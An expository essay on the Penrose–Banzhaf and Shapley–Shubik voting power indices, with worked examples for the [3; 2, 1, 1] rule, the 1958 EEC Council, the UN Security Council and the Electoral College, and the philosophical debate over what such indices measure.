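# The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf Power Indices: A Voter's Own Effort and the Opportunity Others Leave

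## Voting rules, weights and the vote that decides

Voting power is the influence that a voting rule gives each voter over the result, and a power index is a formula that measures it. Researchers have computed power indices for the Council of the European Union, the United Nations Security Council, the International Monetary Fund and the United States Electoral College. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik published one of the two main indices in 1954. The other is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who worked it out in 1965 without knowing that the British geneticist Lionel Penrose had published the main idea in 1946. Both are based on how often one voter, acting alone, would change the result, but they differ in how they average over everyone else's votes.

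A voter's share of the votes can be a very misleading measure of its power. Suppose that three parties hold 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the votes in a council that decides by simple majority. The first party always wins, so no result depends on what the other two do, and neither has any power even though the second has three times as many votes as the third. This example comes from Arash Abizadeh's essay *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* in The Journal of Politics. Members with very unequal weights can also have equal power. In *Voting Power*, Napel (2017) takes a council with shares of 48, 37 and 15 per cent. Any two members can pass a proposal but none can do so alone, so the member with 48 per cent has no more power than the one with 15.

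In 1958 the six founders of the European Economic Community gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each in the Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed twelve of the seventeen votes to pass. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other countries in favour had exactly eleven votes between them, which was impossible because their weights were all even. Luxembourg's vote therefore had no effect on results until the weights changed in 1973, as Felsenthal and Machover (2003) recount in *A Priori Voting Power*.

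In 1967 New York's highest court ruled in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* that a county representative's power to affect the passage of legislation must roughly match his constituency's share of the population. It was not enough for his number of votes to match that share. The New York counties that use towns as districts still compute their weights to the court's standard, according to *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026).

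### Divisions and winning coalitions

Measuring power requires knowing only who the voters are and which combinations of votes pass. There is a finite set of voters, N, and each votes yes or no (most of the literature leaves out abstention). A *division* is a complete record of who votes yes and who votes no, so n voters can divide in 2ⁿ ways. The rule assigns pass or fail to every division, subject to three conditions: a unanimous yes passes, a unanimous no fails, and changing a vote from no to yes never turns a pass into a failure. Theorists call such a rule a *simple voting game*.

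We can also write the rule as a list of *winning coalitions*, the sets of voters whose yes-votes suffice to pass a proposal. If W is the collection of these sets, the three conditions are that N is in W, that the empty set is not in W, and that if S is in W and T contains S, then T is also in W. Felsenthal and Machover dislike the word "coalition", with some reason. It comes from game theory and suggests an alliance, but the members of a winning coalition may just happen to vote the same way. "Winning" is also an odd word, since it refers only to passing a proposal, and voters who oppose a proposal also win when it fails.

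Weights are the most common way to specify a rule. The notation [q; w₁, w₂, …, wₙ] gives the quota first and then each voter's weight, and a proposal passes when the weights of the yes-voters add up to at least the quota. The 1958 Council of Ministers used [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1]. Different weights can describe the same rule. Napel's council of 48, 37 and 15 per cent, for example, has the same winning coalitions as [50; 49, 48, 2] and [2; 1, 1, 1]. Weights can sometimes also represent a rule that is not defined by them. In the Security Council, nine of the fifteen members must vote yes, including all five permanent members. If abstentions are ignored, this is equivalent to a quota of 39, with weight 7 for each permanent member and 1 for each of the other ten.

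Some voting rules cannot be represented by weights. In an example adapted from Napel, six voters form three pairs, A with B, C with D and E with F, and a proposal passes whenever both members of at least one pair vote yes. A and B together can pass a proposal, and so can C, D, E and F together. If weights existed, each of these two sets would have to reach the quota, so the six weights would total at least twice the quota. But A, C and E together cannot pass a proposal, and neither can B, D and F, so the same six weights would have to total less than twice the quota. Napel's real examples include the American system of House, Senate, Vice-President and President, and the procedure for amending the Canadian constitution. A general measure of power therefore has to start from the winning coalitions rather than from weights.

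### Who is critical under [3; 2, 1, 1]

The small rule [3; 2, 1, 1] illustrates most of the difficulties. A proposal passes if voter 1 and at least one other voter say yes, as in a committee whose chair must approve every proposal but also needs a seconder.

A voter is *critical* in a division (some authors say decisive) if a change in her vote would change the result while all the other votes stay as they are. In symbols, voter i is critical with respect to a set S of yes-voters when S with i added is winning and S with i removed is not. The eight divisions look like this:

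| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Weight of yes-votes | Result | Critical voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | Pass | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 3 | Pass | 1, 2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 3 | Pass | 1, 3 |
| Yes | No | No | 2 | Fail | 2, 3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 | Fail | 1 |
| No | Yes | No | 1 | Fail | 1 |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | Fail | 1 |
| No | No | No | 0 | Fail | none |

Voter 1 is critical in six divisions and each of the others in two, so voter 1 has twice the weight of each other voter but three times as many chances to decide the result. When only voter 1 votes yes, the proposal fails, and both of the others are critical because either could have passed it by voting yes. When all three vote no, nobody is critical, because changing one vote would not pass the proposal.

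A voter who is not critical in any division is a *dummy*, as Luxembourg was. A *vetoer* is a voter without whose yes nothing can pass. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) calls such a voter a blocker. Voter 1 is a vetoer because voters 2 and 3 together have a weight of only 2, too little to pass anything without her. She still cannot pass anything alone, unlike the party with 60 per cent, which can pass or block any proposal by itself.

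Weights chosen to match power to population can give a member an unintended veto. Ontario County, in New York State, has a board of 21 members, and some of its decisions need three quarters of the weighted vote. Any member with more than 25 per cent of the weight can block such a decision alone. When de Raaij and colleagues searched for weights that would bring each member's Banzhaf index close to its share of the population, the result gave the Town of Victor, which has 14.1 per cent of the population, 26.5 per cent of the weight. Yet Victor's index stayed close to its population share, so a town can hold a veto and still have modest power by that measure.

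A *pivotal* voter is different from a critical one, though many writers use the two words interchangeably. Suppose the voters join the yes-side one at a time, in some order. The pivotal voter is the one whose arrival turns a losing set into a winning one. In the order 1, 2, 3, voter 1 brings a weight of 2, voter 2 raises it to 3 and is pivotal, and voter 3 joins a set that is already winning. In the order 2, 3, 1, voter 1 is pivotal. Each order has exactly one pivotal voter, whereas a division can have two critical voters or none. Voter 2 is pivotal in the order 1, 2, 3, but she is not critical when all three vote yes, because the proposal would pass without her.

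### What the voter does and what the others leave her

A critical voter's effort consists of changing her own vote while all the others stay fixed. Whether this changes the result depends on how the others have voted. The proposal fails if voter 1 votes no and passes if voters 1 and 3 both vote yes, whatever voter 2 does. Voter 2 therefore decides the result only when voter 1 votes yes and voter 3 votes no, and that combination of votes is her opportunity. Voter 1 has an opportunity unless voters 2 and 3 both vote no. The economist Serguei Kaniovski likewise notes in his lecture slides, *Voting power as a probability when votes are not independent*, that other people create the circumstances in which a voter can be decisive.

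A voter's own choice therefore does not affect whether she is critical, so the divisions in which she is critical come in pairs that differ only in her vote. Voter 2 has one such pair, in which voter 1 votes yes, voter 3 votes no, and voter 2 votes yes in one division and no in the other.

The definition of a critical voter stipulates that the other votes stay fixed, which some find artificial. Beisbart and Bovens (2009), in *How to make a difference*, imagine three people deciding by simple majority, where B always copies A. All three have voted no. By the definition, A is not critical, because changing A's vote alone would still leave two votes against one. But if A had voted yes, B would have too, and the proposal would have passed. Beisbart and Bovens think this second way of reasoning is closer to what people ordinarily mean by making a difference, but the standard measures use the first.

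Peter Morriss, in a book on the concept of power first published in 1987, distinguished *ability* from *ableness*. Ability is what a person could do if circumstances were suitable, while ableness also requires the opportunity to do it. Beisbart (2008), in *Groups Can Make a Difference*, gives the example of John, who has the ability to swim a hundred metres in under a minute but lacks the ableness if there is no suitable pool. Casting a vote takes no skill worth measuring, so Beisbart concludes that a measure of voting power can only measure opportunity.

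Beisbart notes in a footnote that the comparison with swimming fails at one point. John may have the skill and the pool and still choose not to swim, but a voter cannot decline an opportunity in this way. If voter 1 has voted yes and voter 3 no, voter 2 passes the proposal by voting yes and defeats it by voting no, and she has no option that leaves the decision to someone else. Beisbart adds that allowing abstention would not change this. On this account, a voter makes a difference when the outcome depends on what she does, so making a difference is not itself an action.

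Others prefer to speak of ability. Morriss himself took the Banzhaf measure to be a measure of ability, and Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, follows him in treating power as a "generic ability" that lies in the rules of a game and owes nothing to what the players want. Dowding (1990), in *Ableness and ability*, used the deciding voter as a test case against the whole distinction. The political philosopher Brian Barry had granted such a voter ableness but not ability. Dowding granted her neither, only a resource that she can put to powerful use when certain conditions hold. (By the time of *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008), Dowding was calling Morriss's distinction important.)

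If one averages over all divisions equally, it makes little difference whether one calls the average a fixed ability or an expected opportunity, because the number depends only on the rule. The choice of word matters when real voters have known habits. If a voter's colleagues never vote in a way that leaves the result to her, she has no ableness, although the rule, and with it any ability it confers, is unchanged.

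### A priori and a posteriori power

*A priori* power comes from the voting rule alone, while *a posteriori* power also takes into account how people actually tend to vote. Suppose that under [3; 2, 1, 1] voter 3 always votes as voter 1 does. Voter 2's one opportunity to be critical, a yes from voter 1 and a no from voter 3, then never arises. Voter 3 is still critical whenever voter 1 votes yes and voter 2 votes no. The rule treats voters 2 and 3 alike, so their a priori power is equal, but their a posteriori power differs, at least if it is measured by the chance of being critical.

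Felsenthal and Machover defend the a priori approach as a tool for designing and judging constitutions. Under the 1995 voting rule, and the earlier ones back to 1973, Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom each had ten votes in the Council of Ministers. Nobody supposed that this gave them equal influence in practice, since influence also depends on diplomacy, political muscle and how much each government cares about the issue. The weights equalized only the part of their power that came from the rule. The a priori approach leaves out facts that some people consider central. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, point out that an a priori measure gives a member of a permanent minority the same power as anyone else with the same formal vote.

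Much of the argument over power indices concerns three questions. The first is how to weigh the different ways in which the others might vote. The standard measures use simple assumptions about this, and Gelman, Katz and Bafumi object that election data do not support these assumptions and that they lead to wrong conclusions about who has power in real elections. The second is whether a voter's own vote, or what she wants, should count towards her power. Braham argues that preferences should not count, against theorists who have built indices around them. The third is whether a vote that was not needed can still show power. When all three voters reject a proposal under [3; 2, 1, 1], none of them is critical, but their votes are what defeated it. Abizadeh compares them to two assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment, and who each had a part in the killing even though neither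 shot was necessary. Berker, in *How Your Vote Determines a Winner*, goes further and holds that, in a certain sense, a vote does as much to determine the winner in a landslide as in an election decided by one vote.

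## Power as the chance of being critical: the Penrose–Banzhaf measure

In most votes, the winners have no prize to share. When a council adopts a regulation, for example, the regulation applies equally to members who supported it and members who opposed it. A vote gives a member some influence over whether the proposal passes, and people who measure voting power by the chance of being critical define her power under a rule as the chance that the result depends on how she votes. Felsenthal and Machover call this *I-power* (I for influence), as opposed to *P-power*, a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves.

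This view fits secret ballots, where nobody can check whether the others kept a bargain. It also allows a change of rule to make every voter more powerful at once. Suppose a committee of three requires unanimity. A member's vote then matters only if both others vote yes, which is one case in four. If the committee changes to simple majority, her vote matters whenever the other two disagree, which is two cases in four. Every member's influence doubles, although each still has a third of the total.

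### Counting swings

A *swing* for a voter is a set of other voters whose yes-votes are too few to pass a proposal without her but enough to pass it with her. The other n − 1 voters can divide in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, and the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, usually written ψ, is the fraction of these that are swings:

ψᵢ = (number of swings for voter i) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

If all divisions are equally likely, this is the probability that voter i is critical.

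Under [3; 2, 1, 1], voter 1 has a swing in three of the four ways the others can divide, and voters 2 and 3 have one swing each, so the three voters' powers are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Dividing each by their total, 5/4, gives normalised Banzhaf indices of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

### Four routes to the same measure

Penrose took up the subject just after the United Nations was founded. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, connect his 1946 paper with the common hope at the time that the organisation would grow into a world government. Penrose wanted to know how many votes each nation should have in a world assembly, so he needed a measure of what a vote is worth.

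Penrose started from the idea that a powerful voter should be on the winning side more often than a weak one. But even a voter with no influence, called a dummy, will be on the winning side half the time by luck, so Penrose counted only the excess over one half. In a short book of 1952 he doubled this excess, so that a dummy scores 0 and a dictator, whose vote always settles the result, scores 1. He also saw that the doubled figure equals the chance of being critical, though he gave no proof.

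The proof is short. Let ψ be the probability that a voter is critical and r the probability that she gets the result she votes for. Whenever she is critical, she succeeds. When she is not, the others have settled the result between them, and if she is equally likely to vote yes or no whatever they do, she agrees with that result half the time. So

r = ψ + ½(1 − ψ) = ½ + ½ψ, and therefore ψ = 2r − 1.

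This is *Penrose's identity*. In the example, voter 1 succeeds in seven of the eight divisions, so its power is 2 × 7/8 − 1 = 3/4. Voter 2 succeeds in five, so its power is 1/4. In the Council of Ministers of 1958, France was on the winning side in 42 of the 64 possible divisions, Belgium in 38 and Luxembourg in 32, so their powers were 5/16, 3/16 and 0.

The identity requires the voter to be as likely to vote yes as no, and to vote independently of the others. Machover (2007), in *Discussion topic*, points out that it then holds however the others vote. To see why both conditions matter, add a fourth member with no weight to the example, making [3; 2, 1, 1, 0]. She is a dummy, so she has no power however she votes. If she always votes no, she succeeds whenever the proposal fails, which is five times in eight, and the formula 2r − 1 would give her a power of 1/4, the same as voter 2. If she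 copies voter 1 instead, she succeeds seven times in eight, and the formula would give her 3/4. Some theorists treat success as a kind of power in its own right, but outside Penrose's conditions a voter can often succeed without having any influence.

Banzhaf's question came from American constitutional law. In the early 1960s the Supreme Court held that each person's vote should be worth as nearly as possible the same as anyone else's. A legislature could try to comply without redrawing unequal districts by giving their representatives unequal numbers of votes, and Banzhaf asked whether that would work. He cared only about the ratio of one legislator's power to another's, so in 1965 he counted the combinations of votes in which each could change the result. He said he was assuming nothing about how likely the combinations were. Felsenthal and Machover reply that he then had no reason to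 count them all equally. Banzhaf (1968) supplies a reason in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, where he treats all combinations as equally likely a priori and defines a voter's power as the fraction of them in which that voter can change the result. He calls these combinations the voter's "opportunities" to affect the result.

He also anticipated the complaint that his measure depends on a few finely balanced divisions that seldom occur. He answered that those are the divisions that matter, just as engineers test a rope by finding the load that breaks it. The comparison is fair if one wants to know what a vote can do, but we cannot learn from it how often real divisions are so finely balanced.

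In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969), the political scientist Douglas Rae imagines someone choosing how many members of a committee must agree before it acts. Every member will have one vote, so Rae is comparing rules rather than voters. The person does not know what proposals will come up, and wants to minimise the chance that the committee rejects something she supports or adopts something she opposes. This is the same as maximising her chance of success.

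Penrose's identity makes the answer easy to see. If k of the n members must agree, a member is critical when exactly k − 1 of the others vote yes. With five members, the chances are:

| Yes-votes required | Chance of being critical | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 17/32 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 11/16 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 17/32 |

Simple majority is best, and Rae gives the same figure of 11/16 for it. His model leaves out the division in which everyone votes no, because he assumes a member made the proposal, but this does not change which rule is best. He adds that a conservative might mind an unwanted change more than an unwanted failure to change. Such a person might prefer a higher threshold.

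The sociologist James Coleman asked who controls what a voting body does and how capable the body is of acting. He circulated a version of his paper, *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman 1968), three years before it was published in 1971. He objected to treating a vote as a contest for spoils, because the question is usually whether the body will take an action whose consequences the winners cannot divide among themselves. He made an exception for party conventions, where a winning candidate may reward the delegations that backed him.

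According to Felsenthal and Machover, Banzhaf did not know of Penrose's work, and Coleman knew of neither Banzhaf's nor Rae's. They think people kept rediscovering the idea because it is so natural. Four people with such different questions reached essentially the same measure, which is some evidence for this view. But because all four made much the same assumption about how likely each division is, their agreement is not evidence that all divisions are equally likely.

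### Preventing action and initiating it

Coleman split a voter's influence into two parts. Her *power to prevent action* is the chance that she is critical given that a proposal passes, meaning that she could have stopped it by changing her vote. Her *power to initiate action* is the chance that she is critical given that a proposal fails, meaning that her vote would have got it passed. He also defined the *power of a collectivity to act* as the chance A that a proposal passes.

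Under [3; 2, 1, 1], three of the eight divisions pass, so A = 3/8. Voter 1 is critical in all three, and voters 2 and 3 in one each, so their powers to prevent action are 1, 1/3 and 1/3. Of the five divisions that fail, voter 1 is critical in three and the others in one each, so their powers to initiate action are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Voter 1 can block any proposal, but she can make a failing proposal pass only if somebody else supports it.

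Because critical divisions come in pairs, one passing and one failing, a voter is critical in as many passing divisions as failing ones. It follows that

power to prevent = ψ / 2A and power to initiate = ψ / 2(1 − A).

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is the average of the two powers, weighted by how often proposals pass and fail. For voter 1 that is 3/8 × 1 + 5/8 × 3/5 = 3/4. Felsenthal and Machover remark that, oddly, Coleman never took this average.

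A member's power to prevent action can differ greatly from its power to initiate action. Coleman found that the original Security Council was almost unable to act and that enlarging it made action even harder. If we ignore abstentions, the first Council had eleven members and needed seven yes-votes, including those of all five permanent members, so 57 of its 2,048 possible divisions passed, or 2.8 per cent. In the present Council of fifteen, 848 of 32,768 pass, or 2.6 per cent. A permanent member's power to prevent action is 1, while its power to initiate action is less than 0.03. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure combines these into a single figure of about 0.05, from which alone one could not tell that the member holds a veto.

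### Influence as a rate of change

Machover's note contains another reason to regard ψ as a measure of influence. Suppose that a voter votes independently of the others and says yes with probability p. Let B be the probability that the others vote in such a way that the proposal passes whatever she does. A proposal passes if the others carry it without needing her, which has probability B, or if she is critical and votes yes, which has probability ψp because her vote does not depend on theirs. The chance of passage is therefore

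A = B + ψp.

On a graph of A against p, this is a straight line whose slope, ψ, is the rate at which the chance of passage rises as the voter becomes more likely to vote yes. In the example, voters 1 and 3 pass the proposal without voter 2's help one time in four, so for voter 2 the equation is A = 1/4 + p/4. For voter 1 it is A = 3p/4, because nothing passes without her. If a speech raises voter 2's chance of voting yes from 0.5 to 0.7, the proposal's chance of passing rises by 0.05. The same change in voter 1 raises it by 0.15.

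Unlike Penrose's identity, this result holds even when p is not one half and the other voters are not evenly balanced, as long as we calculate ψ from their actual voting probabilities. Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, extended the measure in this way to independent voters with different chances of voting yes.

Morriss expressed the same thing as a price in a thought experiment that Felsenthal and Machover retell. An investor will gain £1 million if a council passes a bill and lose £1 million if it does not. She knows the council's voting rule but nothing about its members, and one of them offers to sell her his vote. Buying it raises his chance of voting yes from one half to one, which raises the chance of passage by ψ/2 and her expected gain by ψ million pounds. Under [3; 2, 1, 1], she should pay up to £750,000 for voter 1's vote and up to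 £250,000 for voter 2's. This is perhaps the most persuasive argument for the measure, because it shows what a vote is worth to someone who cares only about the result.

### What normalising loses

Banzhaf's followers, rather than Banzhaf himself, began rescaling the values to add up to one. This does no harm when comparing voters under a single rule, since voter 1 has three times the power of voter 2 either way, but it causes problems when comparing different rules.

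Under [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], a proposal passes only if the first three voters all say yes, and the fourth has no vote. The first voter's power is 1/4 and her normalised index is 1/3. If the fourth voter also gets a vote, the rule becomes [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], and any three of the four can pass a proposal. The first voter is then critical whenever exactly two of the other three say yes, so her power rises to 3/8. Her index falls to 1/4 because four voters now share the total equally. Anyone who mistook the index for her power would conclude that she had lost power. The reverse happened to Ireland when Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986. Ireland's power in the Council fell, but its index rose because most other members lost much more power.

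Normalising also hides the difference between Coleman's two powers. Both become the normalised Banzhaf index when rescaled to add up to one, and some early readers concluded that he had only repeated Banzhaf's work. As Napel warns, the rescaled figures are also no longer probabilities of being critical. Voter 1 has a normalised index of 3/5 but a 3/4 chance of being critical.

Adding voters' individual powers, in the sense of influence, does not give their power as a bloc, whether or not the figures are normalised. People are tempted to add normalised figures because they sum to one and so look like shares of a whole. In the 1958 Council, the powers of France, Germany and Belgium sum to 0.8125, but if the three had agreed always to vote together, their bloc's power would have been 0.75. The investor would face the same problem. Once she has bought voter 2's vote under [3; 2, 1, 1], voter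 3's is worth nothing to her, because the proposal will now pass if and only if voter 1 supports it.

### The square-root rule

To answer his question about a world assembly, Penrose had to work out how a citizen's power depends on the number of her fellow voters. Suppose that 2k + 1 people decide by simple majority. One of them is critical when the other 2k split evenly, which has probability

ψ = (2k)! / (k! × k! × 2²ᵏ).

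This is 1/2 for three voters, 3/8 for five, 5/16 for seven and about 0.27 for nine. For larger numbers we can use Stirling's approximation, m! ≈ √(2πm) × (m/e)ᵐ. After substituting it for each factorial, most of the terms cancel and leave 1/√(πk). Since k is about half the number of voters n,

ψ ≈ √(2/πn).

A citizen's power therefore shrinks with the square root of the electorate. Among 10,000 voters she has about one chance in 125 of being critical, and among a million about one in 1,250, so a hundredfold increase in voters costs her only nine tenths of her power. The reason is that when n people vote at random, the number of yes-votes usually lands within a few multiples of √n of the halfway point, so a tie is one of roughly √n likely results. (Banzhaf's 1968 derivation contains a slip that makes the constant half what it should be, but the error cancels when he compares one state with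 another.)

Now suppose that each constituency elects a delegate, who votes in an assembly as the majority at home wishes. A citizen can change the assembly's decision only if she is critical in her constituency and her delegate is critical in the assembly. These events depend on different people's votes, so we can multiply their probabilities:

citizen's power = √(2/πn) × delegate's power,

where n is the size of her constituency. For all citizens to have equal power, each delegate's power must be proportional to √n. A country of 100 million people should have ten times the power of a country of one million, and not a hundred times.

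Banzhaf used the same reasoning to show that the Electoral College favoured voters in large states, when many people believed the opposite. New York had about 74 times as many people as Alaska, so a New Yorker was about a ninth as likely to swing her own state. But New York cast 43 electoral votes in one block and Alaska cast only 3, and this advantage outweighed her smaller chance of swinging the state. The New Yorker had nearly twice the Alaskan's power, and 3.312 times that of a resident of the District of Columbia, who had the least. Rae noticed the same effect in a small committee. If three of its five members settle each question by majority among themselves and then vote together, each one's chance of success rises from 11/16 to 12/16, and the other two members become dummies.

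Penrose's rule concerns the delegates' power, but a constitution has to assign them weights. He argued that in a large assembly with a quota of half the total weight, the ratio of two members' powers is close to the ratio of their weights. If so, weights proportional to √n would approximately satisfy the rule. His proof was faulty, and Lindner and Machover, in *LS Penrose's limit theorem*, prove the result only for some special cases. Simulations in *L S Penrose's limit theorem* (2005) supported it for the Penrose–Banzhaf measure at a quota of 50 per cent but not at other quotas. Square-root weights are therefore less certain to give citizens equal power in a body that requires a large majority. The rule also assumes that citizens vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, and *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, by Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, rejects that assumption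 on the evidence of real elections.

### Equal probabilities as ignorance

Defenders of the measure assume that each voter is equally likely to vote yes or no because an a priori measure leaves out everything except the rule, not because they think voters toss coins. Felsenthal and Machover compare equal a priori power with equality before the law, which does not guarantee people equal success. Similarly, Banzhaf argues that a Republican in a solidly Democratic state has little hope of affecting the result because of how her neighbours choose to vote, even though the electoral system treats her the same as them. Coleman also thought that analysing the rules could help predict behaviour but could not do so by itself.

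Equal probabilities then follow from the *principle of insufficient reason*, which says that possibilities should be treated as equally likely if we have no reason to think one likelier than another. The economist Max Albert objected that critics had demolished this principle in the nineteenth century. It does lead to contradictions when the possibilities form a continuous range. If all we know about a square is that its sides are less than two metres long, the chance that they are less than one metre is one in two if we treat all lengths as equally likely, but one in four if we treat all areas as equally likely. Felsenthal and Machover answer that voting does not raise this difficulty, because n voters have exactly 2ⁿ divisions and no division breaks down into smaller possibilities.

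That is a good answer to Albert, but it assumes that someone who knows nothing about the voters should treat all divisions as equally likely. With two voters, this makes the chance that both vote yes one in four. Someone who instead treated totals of zero, one and two yes-votes as equally likely would put it at one in three. That person could claim to know just as little about the voters, so ignorance alone may not determine which average to use.

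The measure's defenders have sometimes also offered it as a forecast. Penrose wrote in 1952 that voting is more random than it seems to the voter, because representatives' future decisions are hard to predict. Felsenthal and Machover think that equal probabilities give the best long-term estimate of actual power in a body like the Council, where the issues and the members' interests keep changing. Banzhaf believed that unequal voting power affected where presidential candidates spent money and whom the parties nominated. Voting records can refute claims like these, but a constitution can be unfair even if nobody ever votes in a way that would expose it.

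## Power as the pivotal place in a random order: the Shapley–Shubik index

Shapley and Shubik proposed their index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). They wanted to predict how a change in a legislature's size or rules would shift power among its members, because a voting system can have a bias its designers did not intend. They imagined voters who are all willing to support a bill and who declare their support one at a time, in a random order. The pivotal voter gets the credit for passing the bill, and a voter's index is the share of all possible orders in which she is pivotal.

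Three voters can line up in six orders. Under [3; 2, 1, 1] these are:

| Order of joining | Running total of weight | Pivotal voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 1 |

The indices are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. They always sum to one without rescaling, because every order has exactly one pivotal voter. Voter 1 has four times the power of voter 2 by this index, but only three times by the Penrose–Banzhaf measure.

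The index is a special case of the *Shapley value*, which Shapley had introduced a year earlier for games in which players can cooperate and divide the proceeds. Such a game assigns each set of players a worth, the amount its members can secure together. A player's marginal contribution to a set is the worth she adds by joining it, and her Shapley value is her average marginal contribution when the players join in a random order. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley called it an unbiased measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In a voting game, winning coalitions are worth 1 and losing ones 0, so a voter contributes 1 when she is pivotal and 0 otherwise.

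There is no need to list all the orders. A voter is pivotal when the voters ahead of her form one of her swings. If that set has s members, they can line up ahead of her in s! ways, and the n − s − 1 voters behind her can line up in (n − s − 1)! ways. Her index is therefore

φᵢ = the sum, over all her swings, of s!(n − s − 1)! / n!

Voter 2's only swing is the set containing voter 1 alone, which has a weight of 1/6. Voter 1 has two one-voter swings, each with a weight of 1/6, and one two-voter swing with a weight of 1/3.

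### The same swings with different weights

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure counts exactly the same swings but gives each a weight of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, whatever its size. With five voters, the weights compare as follows:

| Other voters in favour | Number of such sets | Shapley–Shubik weight of each | Shapley–Shubik weight of all | Penrose–Banzhaf weight of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/16 |
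| 1 | 4 | 1/20 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/30 | 1/5 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/20 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/16 |

The Shapley–Shubik index gives each possible number of supporters the same total weight and divides that weight equally among the sets of supporters of that size. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure gives every set the same weight, so evenly balanced divisions carry the most total weight because there are more of them.

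The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices often differ little. For the rule [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], Napel gives Shapley–Shubik indices of 0.45 for the largest voter, 0.2 for the next and about 0.117 for each of the others, compared with normalised Banzhaf indices of 0.44, 0.2 and 0.12. The two indices also rank the voters in the same order under any rule that weights can represent.

The two measures can differ widely when a few large voters face many tiny ones. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, one person holds 400 of them, and 600 others hold one each. The large holder is pivotal if between 101 and 500 small holders come before her, which covers 400 of her 601 possible places, so her index is about 2/3. Her Penrose–Banzhaf power is almost exactly 1, because if the small holders vote by coin toss, about 300 will vote yes, and the number is practically certain to be between 101 and 500. Banzhaf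 reported in 1968 that Shapley and others expected the two methods to give similar results for large bodies, but Felsenthal and Machover point out that this prediction fails in such cases.

The indices can disagree about which of two voters is more powerful. In an example that Napel takes from the mathematician Philip Straffin, a proposal must pass two chambers. Voters 1 to 4 form one chamber, in which any two yes-votes suffice. Voters 5 to 8 form the other, with weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 3. Voter 1's Penrose–Banzhaf power is 0.188 and voter 6's is 0.172, but their Shapley–Shubik power is 0.093 and 0.105. The Shapley–Shubik index gives more weight to popular proposals, which the first chamber almost always passes without needing voter 1, while voter 6 is still quite often critical in the second chamber.

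### The Security Council

The same effect is much larger in the UN Security Council, which has a quota of nine votes and five members with vetoes. A non-permanent member can be pivotal only in ninth place, after the five permanent members and three of the other nine non-permanent ones. There are 84 ways to choose those three, and each gives a set of eight members with a weight of 8!6!/15!, or 1/45,045. The member's index is therefore 84/45,045, or about 0.0019. The ten non-permanent members together have less than 2 per cent of the total. The permanent members divide the rest, about 0.196 each, or 105 times a non-permanent member's index.

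The ratio of a permanent member's power to a non-permanent member's is only about ten to one by the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. A permanent member has a swing whenever the other four permanent members and at least four of the ten non-permanent members vote yes. This can happen in 848 ways, compared with 84 ways for a non-permanent member to have a swing.

Most of the discrepancy comes from a few swings in which nearly everyone is in favour. One of the permanent member's 848 swings is the set of all fourteen other members. Its Shapley–Shubik weight is 1/15, as much as 3,003 swings of eight members combined, and it supplies a third of the member's index. The 56 swings in which at least eight non-permanent members vote yes supply three quarters of it. On such proposals, only a veto can still change the result. The figure of 105 is therefore reasonable only if near-unanimous support deserves as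 much weight as an even split.

Both ratios also ignore abstention. A permanent member who abstains does not block a resolution, and Felsenthal and Machover found that almost all the literature on voting power had misstated this rule.

### One unknown probability for everyone

A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is also the probability that the voter is critical when everyone votes yes with the same unknown probability p, and every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Once p is fixed, the voters decide independently. The game theorist Guillermo Owen and Straffin developed this interpretation, and Straffin called the shared probability the *homogeneity assumption*.

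For a fixed p, the chance that a particular set of s other voters says yes and the remaining m = n − 1 − s say no is pˢ(1 − p)ᵐ. Averaging over p means integrating this from 0 to 1. Integration by parts gives

∫ pˢ(1 − p)ᵐ dp = [m / (s + 1)] × ∫ pˢ⁺¹(1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹ dp.

Each repetition moves one factor from the "no" side to the "yes" side. After m repetitions, the remaining integral, of pⁿ⁻¹, equals 1/n, and the fractions in front of it multiply to m!s!/(n − 1)!. The result is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the Shapley–Shubik weight. A voter's index is the sum of these probabilities over her swings.

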